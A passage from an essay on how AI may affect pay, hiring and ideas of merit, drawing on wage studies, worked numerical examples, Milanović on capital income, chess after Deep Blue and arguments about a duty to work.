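The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Other studies give more reasons for doubt. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, Leigh (2026) cites Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that young people's employment had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but firms that adopted chatbots were not driving the fall. In Australia, beginners' employment has mostly held up. Another study suggests that American firms hire fewer young people mainly because it is hard to train and supervise them when staff work from home.

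In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of what people ask Claude to do and compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They estimated how pay changed after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, relative to the others. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the heavy users, and they found no detectable effect on employment. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A loss that large suggests pay ended up several per cent below where it would otherwise have been, which is a much larger effect than a slightly smaller annual raise.

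The losses fell mostly on people who already earned little. The estimated loss was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect in the highest-paid occupations. We would expect the opposite if AI were already destroying the market value of high intelligence. But the comparison would also include the effects of anything else that hurt the exposed occupations after 2023, and the data end in 2025, so they cannot reflect what AI systems learned to do in 2026.

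Losing pay and not being hired give people different grounds for complaint. A programmer whose employer cuts her agreed salary can point to a contract. A graduate who spent five years learning to program but cannot find a job has no contract and has not yet contributed anything, so he has no claim based on legitimate expectations or desert by contribution. He can appeal to the effort he put into his studies, or to a fair insurance scheme of the kind Parr describes. He is a good candidate for such insurance because he could hardly have foreseen the fall in hiring when he enrolled.

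### Complement or substitute?

Loury thinks the most important question about AI and inequality is whether it complements human intelligence or substitutes for it. A top lawyer with AI can survey far more case law and still use her own judgement about what matters, so the tool extends her lead over other lawyers. But AI might work like eyeglasses, which made poor eyesight irrelevant to most jobs without giving anyone a hawk's vision. A nurse with a diagnostic program, for example, might come close to a specialist's judgement.

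Suppose a strong worker, Ines, produces 10 reports a week without AI, and a weak one, Tom, produces 5. Let s be a worker's output without AI. If AI complements skill, output might become s × (1 + s/5), which gives better workers a bigger boost. If it substitutes for skill, output might become s + 20, because the machine writes 20 reports a week for any user, regardless of skill. Reports also get cheaper as they become more plentiful. All the numbers here, including the prices, are invented.

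| | Without AI | AI as complement | AI as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's output | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Tom's output | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Price of a report | $10 | $4 | $3 |
| Ines's earnings | $100 | $120 | $90 |
| Tom's earnings | $50 | $40 | $75 |

Without AI, Ines earns twice as much as Tom. She earns three times as much as he does if AI is a complement, and 1.2 times as much if it is a substitute. She writes 30 reports in both cases with AI, and her ability is the same in all three. If AI is a complement, Tom writes twice as many reports as he did without it but earns less than before.

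Loury thinks the same AI program may extend one person's abilities and merely replace another's. A junior analyst can get a polished financial report from an AI system in seconds, but may not notice that its assumptions make no sense. An experienced analyst would question the report and perhaps throw it away. Loury expects AI to mainly complement high-level thinking at first, and to increase inequality before its benefits spread. He also expects children from stable, well-off homes to learn when to trust AI earlier than other children, which would make equality of opportunity harder to achieve.

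### Narrower gaps in performance

The best-known early evidence suggested that AI works like eyeglasses, helping weaker workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% overall and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. That assistant was far weaker than the systems of late 2026, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

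In a newer experiment with similar results, Guillermo Cruces and his colleagues gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem like those people meet at work, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. People with more education did much better than people with less when neither had AI, but the gap was about three-quarters smaller among those who could use it.

Leigh, who reports both studies, thinks AI might therefore narrow wage differences too. That is possible, but performance and pay can move in opposite directions. When a tool makes a job easy to learn, the people who do it become easy to replace, as weavers found when the good years drew many others into their trade. If AI lets almost anyone do routine office work, beginners may perform nearly as well as veterans while both are paid less. This would be consistent with Edlich and Slok's finding that the lowest earners lost most.

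The experiment also used a single problem that ordinary adults could attempt, so it provides little evidence about work that requires deciding which problems are worth solving. In that work, the gap between good and mediocre mathematicians might well grow.

### New tests for mathematicians

Mathematics departments have usually hired people based on their papers. If a machine can write a respectable paper in an hour, a long list of publications is weaker evidence that the person listed as the author understands the mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. They also want mathematicians to care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding, judgement and the ability to explain.

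This change in what counts as merit is still under way, and it resembles the end of the Chinese examinations. The reformers still want to choose the best mathematicians, but they think a different test would now find them. As in China, the people who prepared for the old test will suffer much of the harm. A shy student who writes excellent papers may do badly in an oral examination, even though her mathematical ability has not changed.

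Applying the new test also requires deciding what mathematicians are for. If a university employs them to produce theorems, it should spend the money on computers instead. If it employs them so that some people understand mathematics and can teach it, a person who can explain a machine's proof has more merit than one who can only produce another proof. But someone must still want to pay for that understanding, and there may not be enough demand to employ all the mathematicians now working.

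In *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), an anonymous mathematician hopes that AI could make the competition fairer. A student at a famous department can ask someone down the corridor to explain an unfamiliar technique or suggest a promising problem. AI offers some of this help to students who have nobody to ask. But the mathematician warns that hiring committees who no longer trust publication lists might fall back on where candidates studied and who recommended them. A reform meant to find real understanding would then reward connections, a practice meritocrats have always opposed.

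### Who would gain if intelligence lost its price?

Bruenig finds it thrilling that AI might destroy the present model of merit. He imagines the mental traits that now bring high incomes becoming worth no more than the ability to multiply four-digit numbers in one's head. People would then find it much harder to believe that the clever are owed far more than everyone else. He admits he does not know how far AI will go, and that society may find another trait to rank people by.

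His hopeful version depends on AI substituting for intelligence across most well-paid work, not only coding, and on ideas about merit changing fairly soon after wages do. Norms that arose from plough farming lasted for generations after most people had stopped ploughing, so respect for clever people could long outlast their high pay. Even if both conditions held, cheap intelligence would not by itself make incomes more equal, since the money that firms stopped paying programmers would go to somebody else.

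In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), Milanović and Nils Gilman describe a class of Americans who are rich from both work and property. Milanović calls this *homoploutia*, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". Members of the class are in the top tenth of the population by pay, by income from capital and by total income. About 3% of Americans belong to it, a share that has grown since the early 1980s, compared with less than 1% of Mexicans. In 2022 the American members received about $20,500 each from capital, or over $80,000 for a family of four, according to the Italian version of the essay, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). About 60% of American families get almost nothing from capital.

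Such a family has both salaries and investments, so it can live on one if the other fails. For forty years, a talented person without property could hope to join this class by earning a high salary and saving part of it. If AI takes over the skilled work, people will no longer be able to join this way, but those who already have will keep their shares.

The forecast depends on who owns the capital, as Milanović shows with an example in a 2025 piece for the Stone Center, which studies inequality. Three people have incomes of 150, 60 and 3, and each gets two-thirds of it from work and one-third from capital. If AI doubles all income from capital, they have 200, 80 and 4, and the richest still has 2.5 times as much as the second. If the richest person instead owns all the capital, the incomes start at 171, 40 and 2. When capital income doubles, they become 242, 40 and 2, and the richest person's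 income rises from about four times the second's to six times.

It also matters whether AI greatly increases output or mainly moves income from workers to owners, a question Milanović raises in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*. With enough extra output, even people who own nothing could become better off, provided some of it reached them through taxes, lower prices or new jobs.

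A programmer who earned a fortune between 1995 and 2025 and invested it poses a problem for meritocrats. Suppose she deserved every dollar of her salary for what she contributed. Her shares may go on paying her for fifty years after a machine has made her skill worthless, and will then pay her children, while a younger programmer with the same ability earns nothing from it. She may be entitled to her dividends in Nozick's sense, but they would be the same if she had won the shares in a lottery, so they no longer measure anything she does. Mulligan's near-ban on inheritance would eventually keep most of this wealth from passing to her children, but it would do nothing about the gap between her and the younger programmer.

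In *The Coming Hyper-Meritocracy*, published in Commonweal, Tom De Luca expects people to keep using merit to excuse inequality. He argues that widespread job losses would allow only an ever-shrinking elite to succeed, and its members would have even more reason to think themselves exceptional. American politicians have long told children that education and hard work will let them shape their own futures. De Luca thinks that if this promise fails college graduates as it once failed factory workers, they too will feel humiliated and may join a populist revolt against the ideal of meritocracy.

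De Luca and Bruenig disagree mainly about what will be left for people to do. If a few jobs still need rare human abilities, competition for them will be fierce and the winners will look impressive, as De Luca expects. If machines are better at those jobs too, there may be nothing left for an elite to be best at. The first situation could also lead to the second. The humiliation De Luca describes seems likelier in the first, because a graduate can see that other graduates succeeded. Losing work to a machine that outperforms everyone would reduce a person's income, but it would give little reason to think less of them.

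### Chess after the machines

Chess players have faced this since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human, yet people still follow the world championship and admire the winner at least as much as they admired champions before computers could beat them.

Chess fans can still admire human champions when machines play better, because they admire what a person can do with a human memory and a few hours on the clock, not the supply of good moves that the world needed. A machine that finds a better move does not make the champion's move easier to find, just as a motorcycle does not make a sprinter slow. The champion still deserves the title, which is for the best human player.

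Anyone who only wants to know the best move can get it free. Like LeBron James, champions earn money because spectators and sponsors want to watch people compete. A few stars earn a good living, but most strong players need another source of income.

Mathematicians can keep the admiration too, because finding a beautiful proof without help is as hard in 2027 as it was in 1927. In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that people could develop their talents and achieve excellence even if nobody needed the results. Their example is sport, which people could still play to the best of their ability if robots provided all the sporting entertainment.

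Mathematicians have less reason than chess players to hope that they will still be paid once AI can do their work. The rules of chess forbid players to consult a computer during a game, and millions of people know enough to enjoy watching, whereas mathematical research has no such rule and hardly anyone can follow it. The outlook is worse for programmers, because a firm that needs payroll software cares whether the software works, and no audience will pay to watch a person write it.

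In Bruenig's example, people are still impressed by someone who can multiply large numbers in their head, but nobody thinks this person is owed a high income. This suggests we can admire a talent without wanting to pay for it. Giving up the idea that intelligence in general deserves extra pay would be harder, because so many influential people owe their position to that idea and have reason to defend it.

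### If people add little to what machines make

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* reports that in every standard economic model of automation, workers' share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. Nobody knows whether automation will go that far, but the possibility is a good test of the view that people deserve income in proportion to their contribution.

Suppose machines produce 970 units of goods by themselves. Ana's work adds 20 and Ben's adds 10, for a total of 1,000. Cleo would like to work, but she can do nothing better or more cheaply than a machine. If all 1,000 units should go to people in proportion to their contributions, Ana gets 667, Ben gets 333 and Cleo gets nothing. Ana would receive over 300 units more than Ben because she made 10 more.

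It seems more sensible to say that Ana deserves 20 and Ben deserves 10, and that their contributions don't determine who should have the other 970. If all three shared that equally, Ana would have about 343 in total, Ben 333 and Cleo 323. Ana would still get more for doing more, and the three would live almost equally well.

The owners of the machines may reply that the 970 is their contribution. A meritocrat can credit those who took risks or invested wisely. An owner who inherited the machines is more like the man who charges people to pick fruit from a wild orchard, since the machines would work just as well for anyone. The machines also depend on centuries of mathematics and programming, so Alperovitz and Daly's argument about inherited knowledge would apply to nearly everything the economy produced.

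None of this refutes desert by contribution, since it would still be unfair to give Ben more than Ana when he contributed less. But the principle would apply to only 30 of the 1,000 units, and people who now treat it as the whole of economic justice would need another principle for the rest.

### A duty to work

A society might respond by creating work. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, where many needs go unmet.

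Bruenig suggests that most people may want a boss and somewhere to go in the morning, even when machines can do everything. They could then have jobs as a hobby, much as some people now enjoy truck-driving simulators. He sees no harm in this by itself, but worries that the majority might also keep believing that only workers deserve an income, and make everyone else take jobs too.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns help to distinguish the two proposals. They define work as activity that meets other people's needs, whether or not anyone pays for it. Sperling's carers would therefore be working, but Bruenig's hobbyists would not, however much effort they made. They argue that people can get most of the usual benefits of work elsewhere, including income, excellence, community and a sense of meaning, at least if the state guarantees everyone an income. Only contributing to society is inherent to work,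 and they think this might matter less in a world that no longer needed most people's contributions.

The usual argument for a duty to work is that people who live on what others produce should do something in return. This argument is much weaker if machines produce nearly everything, because living on a share of the machines' output does not make anyone else work harder. But Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect some care for children, the sick and the old to remain human work, and they argue that justice requires people to share its burdens equally. If a town of 1,000 adults needs 6,000 hours of such care a week, each adult owes six hours, and a law requiring 40 would make each of them do 34 hours of unneeded work.

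But equal hours may not be best for the people who need care. An old man might prefer one patient, experienced carer to a succession of reluctant neighbours each doing their six hours. The town could pay volunteers generously to do most of the care, funded by part of everyone else's share. The carers would then be among the best-paid people in town, for much the same reason that Feinberg thought the garbage collector deserved extra pay.
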